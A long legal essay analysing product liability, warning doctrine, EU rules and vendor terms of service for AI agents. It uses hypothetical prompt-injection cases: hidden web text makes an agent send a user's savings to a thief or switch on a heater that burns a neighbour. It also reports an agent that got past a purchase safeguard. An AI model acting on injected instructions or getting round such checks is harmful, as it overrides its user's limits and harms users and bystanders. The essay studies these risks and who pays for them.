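Under section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the current version, a product can be defective in three ways. It has a manufacturing defect if the individual item departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a cracked neck. It has a design defect, under section 2(b), if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect, under section 2(c), if a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without one.

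A plaintiff with a failure-to-warn claim therefore has to prove that the vendor could foresee the risk, that it failed to give a reasonable warning, and that this failure caused the harm. The harm must also be of a kind that product law covers, which is the hardest requirement for many users of AI agents to meet.

### What makes a warning adequate

Courts consider a warning's content, clarity and strength of wording, and who is likely to use the product. Anthropic's example of an email that tells Claude to transfer $1,000 should do well by these standards, because readers learn what the attack looks like and what they could lose. Microsoft's vague consent dialog does worse, although a court would probably consider it together with the more specific support page.

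Where a warning appears also matters. A receptionist could reasonably argue that a warning about payments belongs on the screen where she connects her bank account, not in a help article. The vendor could reply that it can't put every danger on that screen, and courts recognise that people who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

The law sets no clear point at which a warning becomes adequate, which helps plaintiffs. After any accident, a lawyer can describe a larger or more specific warning that would have cost the seller almost nothing. Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement, call failure to warn "a doctrine in distress". They had complained two decades earlier that plaintiffs could get such claims to a jury on rhetoric alone. If they are right, vendors have a legal reason to warn about everything, whether or not that helps users.

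### Whether a better warning would have helped

The plaintiff also has to show that an adequate warning would have changed what happened. This is hard to prove because it depends on what someone would have done with a warning they never saw.

Many courts help the plaintiff with a presumption that goes back to the Restatement of 1965. Under comment j to section 402A, a seller that gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". Manufacturers used this sentence to argue that a product is not defective if it is safe for people who follow its warnings. Courts in many states then applied the same assumption in the plaintiff's favour, presuming that she would have heeded an adequate warning and that the lack of one therefore caused the accident. Lawyers call this the heeding presumption, and the seller can try to rebut it.

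The presumption can decide a case about an AI agent. A plaintiff normally has to show that her version of events is more than 50% likely. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of the paid testers refused the dangerous command. That evidence alone would not prove that a prompt would probably have saved her. The presumption instead requires the vendor to show that she would have ignored the prompt. If the vendor can't, it is liable for the whole loss, not 13.6% of it.

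The vendor's best evidence would be her own record, which might show that she had approved every earlier prompt within a second. If she never opened the support page, she can't easily claim that better wording there would have protected her, though she can still argue that the vendor put the warning in the wrong place. But proof that users ignore the vendor's warnings is also a good argument that the vendor should have made the design safer.

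### Why a warning may not be enough

Under comment l to section 2 of the 1998 Restatement, a seller that can reasonably design a risk out of its product generally has to do so, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The drafters wrote that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on warnings and design, points out that this conflicts with the older comment j, under which a warning could make up for a design flaw.

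A Texas case described in FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* shows how much the choice between comments j and l matters. A man mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim after seeing a prominent warning not to, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing someone into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design. Under comment j the man would probably have lost, since the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the warning. The Texas Supreme Court preferred comment l and upheld his award.

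California's courts have taken a similar approach. In *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997), excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, the court explained that an adequate warning defeats a failure-to-warn claim but is only one factor in a design-defect claim.

Engineers have much the same order of preference, which they call the safety hierarchy. They first try to remove a hazard, then guard against what they can't remove, and warn only of what is left. A November 2025 article in In Compliance Magazine connects this hierarchy to the law of foreseeable misuse: a maker can predict that some users won't follow its warnings, so it should design with those users in mind.

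For a browser agent that can reach a bank account, removing the hazard might mean blocking bank websites. A guard might let the agent pay only people the user has paid before, or require the user to complete every transfer by hand. An approval prompt is harder to classify because it makes the agent wait, as a guard would, but protects only a user who reads it, as a warning does. A plaintiff would therefore do better to propose a limit that the software enforces. She could also point to Anthropic's "auto mode", which caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

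Vendors can reasonably reply that, under comment l, adequate warnings are normally enough when no alternative design is reasonable. OpenAI has said publicly that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If nobody knows how to build an agent that always ignores strangers' instructions, a court can hardly blame a vendor for failing to do so.

But the plaintiff needs only a reasonable design that would have prevented this particular harm, not a cure for prompt injection. A rule against paying strangers would have protected her savings, even though the model would be as easy to fool as before. The argument then moves to lost usefulness, because an agent with that rule can't pay a new plumber or shop at a new store. Courts weigh the risks a design change would remove against the usefulness it would sacrifice. According to *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article on the 1998 version, the overwhelming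 majority of courts use this "risk-utility" balancing.

States differ on what a plaintiff must prove. Steenson (1998) explains in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* that a plaintiff in Minnesota doesn't have to prove a feasible alternative design as part of her basic case. In California, a plaintiff can sometimes win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Vendors' warnings might lower that expectation, but their advertisements for agents that work while the user is away raise it.

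Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law needs only modest changes to deal with agents, and that courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A seller is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, so a general warning would be a poor defence. But every copy of a model has the same weakness, which looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect.

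### Warning the company in the middle

Anthropic asks integrators to tell their users about "relevant risks" and get their consent. If the dental software company ignores the request, the receptionist gets no warning, and Anthropic will want to argue that it met its duty to warn by asking the company to pass the warning on.

That defence usually works in medicine, where a drug company can satisfy its duty by warning the prescribing doctor, whom lawyers call a learned intermediary. The doctor examines the patient, compares the drug with other treatments and has a professional duty to put the patient first. An integrator does none of this. The dental software company has never met the receptionist, and it earns more if the warning doesn't deter her employer from buying.

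A related rule concerns sophisticated users, people who already know of a danger through their work. A vendor of a coding agent could argue that professional programmers don't need to be warned about the effects of deleting a database. The argument is weaker for prompt injection, which many programmers have never had to deal with, and it wouldn't work at all if the user were a receptionist.

For other products there is no fixed rule. Under the 1998 Restatement, courts ask whether the supplier reasonably relied on the intermediary. They consider how serious the danger is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned users directly. California's Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case. The supplier must either warn its buyer or know that the buyer already understands the danger, and in both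 cases it must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn users.

Under this test, the single sentence in Anthropic's documentation only partly protects the company. The warning to integrators is detailed, but the instruction about end users is so vague that almost any notice would satisfy it. A vendor that never checks on integrators would also have trouble showing that it was reasonable to rely on them. Anthropic can fairly answer that it doesn't know who the receptionist is and has no screen on which to warn her, but it could still write the warning and require integrators to display it.

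The vendor may have a different defence as the supplier of a component. Under section 5 of the Restatement, the seller of a part is liable if the part itself is defective, or if the seller played a substantial role in building it into the finished product and doing so made that product defective. A company that sells ordinary steel isn't liable for a badly designed ladder made from it. A model vendor could similarly argue that it isn't liable for harm that results from an integrator connecting its model to a bank account.

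The comparison to a parts supplier is limited because the tendency to follow instructions in strangers' text comes from the model itself, wherever the integrator puts it. Some vendors also do more than supply a part. Anthropic runs its own prompt-injection filter and turns it off for developers who ask, so a plaintiff could argue that Anthropic took part in the decision to leave her unprotected.

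### Whether an agent is a product

All of these rules assume that the agent is a product. Makers of defective products can be strictly liable, while people who provide services are usually liable only for negligence, a lack of reasonable care. The difference narrows for warning and design claims, which also depend on what was reasonable. But a vendor that convinces the court its agent is a service can get the product claims dismissed at the start.

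Section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as a tangible thing, or something that people buy and use in a sufficiently similar way. The leading case on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. The company argued that software is not a tangible good, but a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim on 21 May 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) emphasises that the ruling treats the app as a product only so far as the defect lies in its design, and not in the ideas its chatbots express. The judge also allowed claims against a supplier of the underlying technology to continue, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

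*Garcia* was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the case never reached a verdict. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* lists product status, causation and free speech among the disputes the case left open. OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In the cases that California's courts are handling together, it has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

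In October 2026 Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, still described this as a threshold question that courts must resolve. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), he argues that judges ask whether an AI system's output works like a tangible product but have not explained why tangibility should matter. Legislators may settle the question first. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a bill that would do so by statute and make companies that provide chatbots strictly liable.

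These disputes are about conversations, and agents should be easier to classify as products. A chatbot's maker can argue that the plaintiff is really complaining about words, and so invoke the constitutional protection of speech. That argument is much harder to make about a bank transfer. The judge in *Garcia* separated an app's design from the ideas in it, and an agent's power to send money without asking is plainly part of its design. The vendor's better argument is that the agent is a service, because the vendor runs it on its own computers and changes it constantly.

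### When the only loss is money

Section 1 of the Restatement, quoted in Ausness's *Danger Is My Business* (2014), makes sellers liable for "harm to persons or property". This includes financial losses that result from such harm, such as wages lost during a hospital stay. Lawyers call a loss of money alone pure economic loss, and plaintiffs usually cannot recover it under product law.

Courts have two main reasons for limiting liability for purely financial losses. First, a buyer and a seller can agree in their contract who will bear such a loss and set the price accordingly. Second, financial losses spread widely. One failed server can cost thousands of businesses a day's sales, and judges don't want to make one defendant pay for all of them. The contract argument fits poorly when a receptionist clicked "accept" on terms she had no power to change. The argument about spreading losses is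 stronger, since one copied attack could empty many accounts on the same afternoon.

This rule protects agent vendors more than any warning they could write, because agents mostly lose users' money and data. Its application to data is less certain, since courts have disagreed over whether deleted files count as damaged property. If they do, the owner of a wiped inbox may have a claim. Otherwise, she is in the same position as someone who lost money.

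Florida's supreme court held in *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013) that the economic loss rule applies only to product liability. A Floridian who has lost only money may therefore want to agree with OpenAI that an agent is a service, and sue for negligence. She would still have to persuade the court that the vendor owed her a duty to protect her money.

Plaintiffs who have lost only money are trying other legal theories. The law firm K&L Gates describes a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life wants OpenAI to pay what it spent dealing with meritless, AI-assisted court filings, at least one of which cited a case that didn't exist. The firm calls such theories "product-liability-adjacent".

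### The stolen savings

Suppose the receptionist uses a browser agent at home that can sign in to her bank to pay bills. She asks it to find a better interest rate for her savings of $20,000. A comparison site contains hidden text that tells the agent to open the best account by sending the whole balance to an account number that belongs to a thief, and the agent sends the money without asking her. She has never opened the vendor's documentation, which describes this kind of attack and advises against letting the agent use a bank account unsupervised.

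She has a fair argument that the agent is a product, at least before a judge who follows *Garcia*. To defend its warning, the vendor can point to a page that describes almost exactly what happened. She can answer that a vendor able to detect a bank's website could have warned her there, and many courts would presume that she would have heeded that warning. The vendor would try to rebut that presumption with its logs.

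Her design claim is stronger. The documentation doesn't defeat it under comment l, and she can propose a simple alternative, such as blocking payments to strangers unless the user types in the amount herself. Google already has the user complete the last step of some payments, which suggests the idea is practical.

A crime doesn't usually excuse a company whose product should have guarded against it, so the vendor probably can't escape liability by blaming the thief. K&L Gates notes that California's AB 316 also limits the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. The vendor may still blame the user for giving the agent unsupervised access to her savings, and a jury that agreed could reduce her award.

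So far she has a respectable case, but her only loss was money. She could argue that stolen savings are harm to property in the ordinary sense, and a sympathetic judge might listen, but most judges would probably treat the loss as purely economic and dismiss the product claims. The vendor's lawyers would raise this issue at the start, so the court might never consider whether the warning was adequate.

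We can use invented numbers to see how much this one rule matters. Say she has a 60% chance of showing that the agent is a product, then a 50% chance of proving a defect, and then a 70% chance of proving that the defect caused her loss. Her chance of proving all three is 21%. If there is only a 10% chance that product law covers her loss, her overall chance falls to 2.1%, and the claim is worth about $420. Expert evidence on alternative designs would cost far more than that, so she might not find a lawyer.

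Her bank may not help either. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The bank has also removed the hazard on its side by blocking outside agents from signing in to or acting on customers' accounts, according to Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026).

### If a neighbour gets hurt

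Suppose the receptionist also lets the agent manage the devices in her home, and the hidden text instead causes it to turn on a portable heater while she is out. The heater sets fire to a curtain, and a neighbour suffers burns that cost $400,000 in treatment and lost wages.

Because he has a bodily injury, the rule on pure economic loss no longer applies. With the same invented odds for the earlier steps, his chance of success is 21% instead of 2.1%, and his claim is worth about $84,000. A bystander can sue the maker of a defective product even though he never bought or used it, and the vendor's terms can't bind someone who never accepted them.

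The warning still affects him, even though he has never seen it. On a failure-to-warn claim, the court would ask whether the vendor adequately warned the people who could have prevented the fire, which here means the receptionist. If the vendor did, he loses that claim because of a support page he had no reason to read. His design claim survives and is stronger than the receptionist's, because the vendor can't argue that he chose to take the risk or ignored advice about how to avoid it.

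The warning can also cost the neighbour money. In many states a jury divides the blame, and each defendant may have to pay only its own share. If the receptionist ignored a clear warning and the jury puts 30% of the blame on her, the neighbour has to collect $120,000 from her instead of from a technology company. In some states the jury can also assign a share to the attacker, who may never be found.

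The vendor might also argue as OpenAI has in Florida, in another of the suits over the university shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. A chatbot's maker can at least say that a human decided to shoot, but here the agent itself turned on the heater, after an attack of a kind its vendor had described in writing.

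### The European rules

The EU will soon answer several of these questions by statute. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive 2024/2853, covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction changed this date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so an update that let an existing agent make payments might bring it under the new rules if the vendor hadn't foreseen the change in its original risk assessment.

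The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, so the argument OpenAI is making in Florida would fail under it. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. If the model inside is defective, its vendor is liable too, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either. The vendor is not liable if the defect comes from the integrator's design, such as connecting the model to a heater with no limits. None of the directive's exemptions covers a vendor that merely asked the integrator to warn people.

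Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the seller presents the product, including its labels and instructions, so a warning has some weight. But the European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that manufacturers can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". They also counted a machine operator's lapse of concentration as foreseeable, and that lapse is much like that of someone approving her fiftieth prompt of the day. A preamble doesn't create rules by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

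A defect is also easier to prove in Europe than in the United States. A US plaintiff often needs an expert to describe a better design. If an AI system's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a European court must presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the vendor can rebut the presumption.

These rules would protect the neighbour well. The vendor's liability to him doesn't shrink even if someone else, such as an attacker or a careless receptionist, contributed to the harm. If national law allows, the vendor could later seek the receptionist's share from her. A warning could count against the receptionist if she were the injured person, because courts may reduce compensation for people who were themselves at fault. The vendor can't limit or exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

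She couldn't recover her stolen savings under the directive. It covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes, but pure economic loss and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves. If the theft caused a medically recognised psychological illness, she could claim for therapy and lost income, but still not for the $20,000.

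The table compares what product law covers when a hijacked agent causes harm. In every row, the claimant would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

| Loss | US product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The receptionist's savings | Usually not covered | Not covered |
| Her family photos, with no backup | Depends on whether the court treats data as property | Covered |
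| The dental practice's patient records, deleted | Depends on the same question | Not covered, because the data is professional |
| The same records, leaked to a stranger | Mostly a matter for privacy law | Not covered; data protection law applies |
| The neighbour's burns | Covered | Covered |

The exclusion of professional data applies even if the owner also uses the files privately, so a European professor in William Baude's position could not have claimed for his lecture notes. Someone who can restore files from a backup at no cost may have nothing to claim either.

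A directive takes effect through national laws, and many of these are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 member states that had finished their laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). An Austrian burned by a hijacked heater might therefore have to rely on the old law for a while, although courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

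The national laws will also differ a little. In an update this August to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) found that most of the published drafts excuse a manufacturer from liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time, but Finland's doesn't. This should make little difference for prompt injection, since vendors have been describing the problem for two years.

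The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove under national law, including in countries whose law compensates lost money, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. For now, the receptionist's chances of recovering her savings in Europe would depend on where she lives. French law has a general rule on fault that can cover lost money, while German tort law mostly leaves pure economic loss to contracts.

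## What terms of service move onto users, and whom they cannot bind

The receptionist probably can't recover her stolen $20,000 under product law, so she might turn to her contract with the vendor. But the vendor wrote that contract, partly to limit what she could claim.

Warning users about a risk is different from making them responsible for it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that Gemini may make purchases or share data with third parties unexpectedly, and asks users to supervise its tasks closely. That warning doesn't settle who pays for an unexpected purchase. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users "responsible for actions [OpenAI's agents] take and content they share on your behalf", but that sentence doesn't describe what might go wrong.

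### How a contract moves a loss

A seller uses a warranty disclaimer to avoid making promises about a product. US law reads some promises into many sales, such as that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but a seller can usually avoid them by selling "as is". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), its contract with individuals, disclaim any promise that content will be secure or that the service won't lose it. Microsoft's consumer terms for Copilot (2025) go further and describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", although they also cover shopping and other actions that Copilot takes for users. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that Microsoft plans to change the "entertainment" line.

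A disclaimer protects the vendor against the complaint that the agent didn't work as promised. The receptionist could still claim the vendor was careless, but a liability cap limits what she can recover for that too. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the same cap but count only six months' fees. On a $20-a-month plan, she could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, no more than about 1% of her savings.

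An indemnity makes one party cover claims that outsiders bring against the other. Anthropic requires consumers to indemnify it for claims related to their use of Claude, including actions Claude takes, and Microsoft requires much the same of Copilot users. OpenAI requires this only of businesses. If an outsider won $400,000 from Anthropic over something the receptionist's agent did, Anthropic could in theory require her to pay the full amount, because the terms cap its liability to her but not hers to Anthropic.

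Responsibility clauses are the vaguest of these tools. Anthropic makes users responsible for "all Actions", and Microsoft makes them "solely responsible" for Copilot's actions and the consequences. Neither company says to whom the user is responsible. Such a clause might mean only that the user has to deal with the shop if her agent orders the wrong thing. It might also mean that she gives up any claim against the vendor, but many US courts require clearer wording before they excuse a company from liability for its own negligence.

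As on the support pages, the wording leaves some room for argument after an attack. Microsoft defines actions as tasks Copilot performs at the user's request, and Anthropic defines them as things Claude does based on the user's inputs. The receptionist can say she never requested the transfer to the thief, but the transfer did begin with her input.

OpenAI's newer clause gives a vendor more grounds for blaming the user. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates it to 30 September 2026. The clause makes users responsible and also requires them to give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, review what the agent does and monitor their accounts. If a user sues after an accident, OpenAI can ask which of these things she did. Few users will have done them all, given how people behave with approval prompts.

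### What businesses get instead

Businesses usually sign different terms from consumers, and the table compares the two. OpenAI's business row is based on the May 2025 version of its services agreement.

| Terms | Most the vendor pays the customer | Outsiders' claims the customer must cover | Outsiders' claims the vendor must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | None | None |
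| Anthropic, consumers | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | Any related to the customer's use | None |
| Microsoft, Copilot consumers | Set in a separate agreement | Any related to the customer's use | None |
| OpenAI, businesses | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Those about the customer's content, own applications or breaches of the agreement | Intellectual property only |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | Those about the customer's data or breaches of the usage rules | Intellectual property only |

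The indemnities in the last column have little to do with the ways agents typically fail. Vendors introduced them when customers worried that a chatbot might reproduce someone's copyrighted text. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that such protection has many exceptions and generally excludes users of free versions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* may oblige the company to defend a customer whose agent copies a photographer's picture into a newsletter, but they don't oblige it to defend one whose agent emails a patient's records to a stranger.

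OpenAI gives business customers one useful warranty, that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. The more fully the documentation discloses a weakness, the less this warranty covers, because an agent compromised by prompt injection may still match documentation that says this can happen.

OpenAI's liability cap doesn't apply to its gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Haykel (2025) points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that agents can cause harm even when nobody designed them with gross negligence. This exception may therefore seldom help. OpenAI accepts no liability to businesses for beta services. Vendors often release agents as previews, so a business may have the least protection when a feature is newest.

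The agreement burdens integrators most. Suppose the dental software company builds its product on OpenAI's model, and a patient sues OpenAI over what the product did. The software company has to cover the claim because it concerns the company's own application. OpenAI's liability cap doesn't limit that payment, since the cap excludes indemnities.

A small practice may not get business terms at all. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* lists the consumer terms as covering the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Cowork, and Anthropic also applies them to organisations on a Pro plan. A dentist who buys one Pro subscription for the office therefore gets the lower cap and the broad indemnity. A hospital group can afford a lawyer and may be able to negotiate.

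### When the terms hold

A contract binds only people who agreed to it. US courts ask whether the company gave the user reasonable notice of the terms and whether she did something that showed agreement. Clicking a button beside a visible link to the terms is normally enough, even if she never opened them, but a link at the bottom of a page with no button often isn't.

Terms added after a user signs up are harder to enforce. A user who signed up in 2024, for example, never clicked to accept OpenAI's agent clause. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that materially harm users, and it treats anyone who keeps using the service as having agreed. A court deciding whether a change binds a user would want to see that notice.

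Judges can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. In California, whose law governs OpenAI's terms for individuals, the user has to show some unfairness both in how the contract was made, such as a take-it-or-leave-it form, and in what it contains. Judges may well enforce a low liability cap on a $20-a-month subscription, since that price can't pay for much insurance. An unlimited indemnity from a receptionist to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be much harder to defend. A California statute also stops companies from using contracts to avoid responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law.

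US law restricts these terms more for bodily injury than for financial loss. Under the 1998 Restatement, a contract can't bar or reduce a valid product-liability claim by someone injured by a new product. Under the commercial code that US states share, limiting compensation for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable. An agent may not count as goods, but most vendors still add "to the extent permitted by law" and leave courts to decide which terms hold. This makes the contract safer for the vendor, but users can't tell which terms apply to them.

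European consumers are better protected. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's disadvantage. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that limit a seller's liability for death or injury, and those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the seller fails to perform. A national court generally has to strike out an unfair term and can't rewrite it to make it reasonable, so a vendor that limits its liability too broadly may lose the whole clause.

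Vendors have adapted their terms for Europe. OpenAI has separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In its services agreement for the same region, Microsoft promises consumers reasonable care and skill, and does not limit its liability for injury or death caused by its negligence. It still excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profit, unless it was at least grossly negligent. The 1993 directive protects only people acting outside their trade, so a European dentist who uses a Pro plan for her practice would be subject to Anthropic's consumer terms without the protection of consumer law, unless her country also protects small businesses.

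Courts have tested few of these rules on agents. ConductAtlas' *Agentic AI Actions and User Responsibility* says there is no settled precedent on users' liability for an AI system's actions. Arbitration may keep it unsettled. Unless a user opts out within 30 days, OpenAI's terms send most disputes to a private arbitrator and bar users from suing as a group, though they can still use small claims courts. Few users will hire a lawyer to challenge a $240 cap.

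### Whether a help page is part of the contract

Anthropic repeats its responsibility clause on the Cowork support page, and Google's equivalent for auto browse is also on a help page. A user doesn't normally accept a help page by reading it. The page usually becomes part of the contract only if the terms she accepted incorporate it.

Anthropic requires consumers to follow any guidelines it posts on its services, and OpenAI requires compliance with "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies". A user can comply with an instruction, such as not scheduling purchases. It is harder to see how she could comply with the statement that she is responsible for everything Claude does, because it contains no instruction.

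These clauses may therefore do more to turn the advice into a duty than to strengthen the responsibility clause. If a court accepted that reading, the receptionist who schedules her supply order for seven every morning would be breaching her contract as well as ignoring advice, and Anthropic's indemnity covers breaches. She could answer that the page uses the language of advice, such as "be cautious" and "consider", and that nobody could follow all of it and still use the product. A court would probably sympathise with that argument. The question matters less for Anthropic because its terms already contain a responsibility clause.

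### When an agent's act binds its user

Terms of service govern what the receptionist and the vendor owe each other. The shop that receives her agent's order has its own claim, which depends on whether the agent's act counts as hers.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows automated programs to form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-Sign Act has a similar effect, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The uniform act's drafters, who finished it in 1999, treated such a program as a tool whose user is normally responsible for the results.

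Suppose the dental practice's agent orders 400 boxes of gloves instead of 40. The shop can't see what the receptionist asked for, and an order from the practice's account looks genuine, so the practice probably has to pay. If the agent ordered 40,000 boxes for a two-chair office, the shop should have noticed the error, and the ordinary law of mistake might let the practice cancel.

The uniform act also has a rule on errors, but it fits agents badly. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system can undo the transaction if the system gave her no chance to correct the mistake. She must also report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have used them. The rule was written for a person who types 400 when she means 40, but when an agent places the order, the person has typed nothing, and the agent may have clicked through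 a page that asked it to check the order.

The egg purchase by OpenAI's Operator raises the same problem. Haykel notes that the journalist had logged the agent in to his grocery account without authorising it to buy anything, and that the agent got past a safeguard meant to stop such purchases. The grocer knew none of this and saw only an order for eggs from a customer with a saved card.

A user trying to recover money after a payment error may be referred from one company to another. OpenAI tells users to raise payment errors promptly with their bank or payment provider, and Microsoft sends them to the merchant or the card issuer. US law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but a transfer generally isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave login details to the person who made it. It is unclear whether a program counts as such a person.

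A company that uses an agent to serve its own customers is even less able to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling to his grandmother's funeral. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before travelling. As Haykel recounts, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled in February 2024 that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot said. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

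The correct policy was on another page of the same website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another, so the accurate disclosure didn't protect the airline. The ruling concerned a small claim for a few hundred dollars and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would easily apply to a dental practice whose AI agent promises a patient a free check-up. The practice couldn't defend itself against the patient's claim by citing its vendor's terms.

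A customer who knows an offer is absurd is in a weaker position. Haykel also describes users who talked a car dealer's chatbot into "selling" a Chevrolet Tahoe worth about $70,000 for $1. A court would probably not give them the car, whatever the chatbot called the offer.

### Why it matters who pays

Shifting a loss also changes who has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs the vendor $30 per user a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10,000 loss from 1% to 0.2%. The expected loss falls by $80, from $100 to $20, which is more than the safeguard costs, so it is worth building.

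The vendor compares the $30 only with its own share of the $80. It comes out ahead if that share is more than 30/80, or 37.5%, that is, if it pays more than $3,750 each time the loss happens. The table applies this to the caps on a $20 monthly plan, assuming every user who suffers a loss claims the maximum.

| Vendor's liability | Payment per loss | Vendor's yearly saving per user | Worth $30 to the vendor? |
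|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | $10,000 | $80 | Yes |
| 37.5% | $3,750 | $30 | Breaks even |
| 12-month cap | $240 | $1.92 | No |
| Six-month cap | $120 | $0.96 | No |

Many users won't claim, so even the small savings are an optimistic estimate. If only half the victims claim, a vendor liable for 60% of each loss bears 30% of the total and wouldn't build the safeguard.

Users also control some of the risk, and they would have less reason to be careful if the vendor paid for every loss. Suppose a user could spend $5 worth of effort a year on limiting the agent's permissions, and this lowered the chance of a loss by a further 0.1 percentage points whether or not the vendor had built its safeguard. This would save her $10 in expected losses if she bore all of them, so she has reason to make the effort only if she bears more than half. If the vendor bore 45% of losses and the user 55%, both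 would take their precautions. Current terms leave the user with more than 97%, far more than is needed to keep her careful, and the vendor's remaining share is far too small to justify building its safeguard.

Vendors also have reasons outside the contract to prevent losses. A buyer who understood the safeguard would pay up to $80 extra for it, so a vendor could build it for $30 and make a profit. With a $240 cap, the vendor would still build the safeguard if bad publicity from each accident also cost it more than $3,510 in lost business.

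There is decent evidence that these pressures work to some degree. Vendors have built injection filters and sandboxes despite the caps on their liability, and OpenAI held back a model. But buyers can reward only what they can see, and most vendors publish no safety results for their agents. A journalist's wiped database makes the news, but a receptionist who loses $300 to an agent's strange purchase will more likely blame herself, in which case the vendor loses almost nothing.

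Haykel discusses a bargain in which companies get immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and public disclosures. Liability caps in terms of service already give vendors much of that immunity, at least against their own customers, without requiring audits or disclosures.

### People who agreed to nothing

A contract generally can't take away the rights of someone who isn't a party to it. This gives only limited help to other people affected by an agent, because they still need a legal claim of their own.

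Of the people who never accepted the terms, those who share a device with a user are the closest to the contract. If a dentist turns on an agent on the office computer and the agent leaks the receptionist's personal files, the dentist's agreement doesn't normally limit what the receptionist can claim. But if she uses the dentist's account, the dentist may be responsible for her mistakes, because Anthropic prohibits account sharing and holds account holders responsible for all activity under their accounts.

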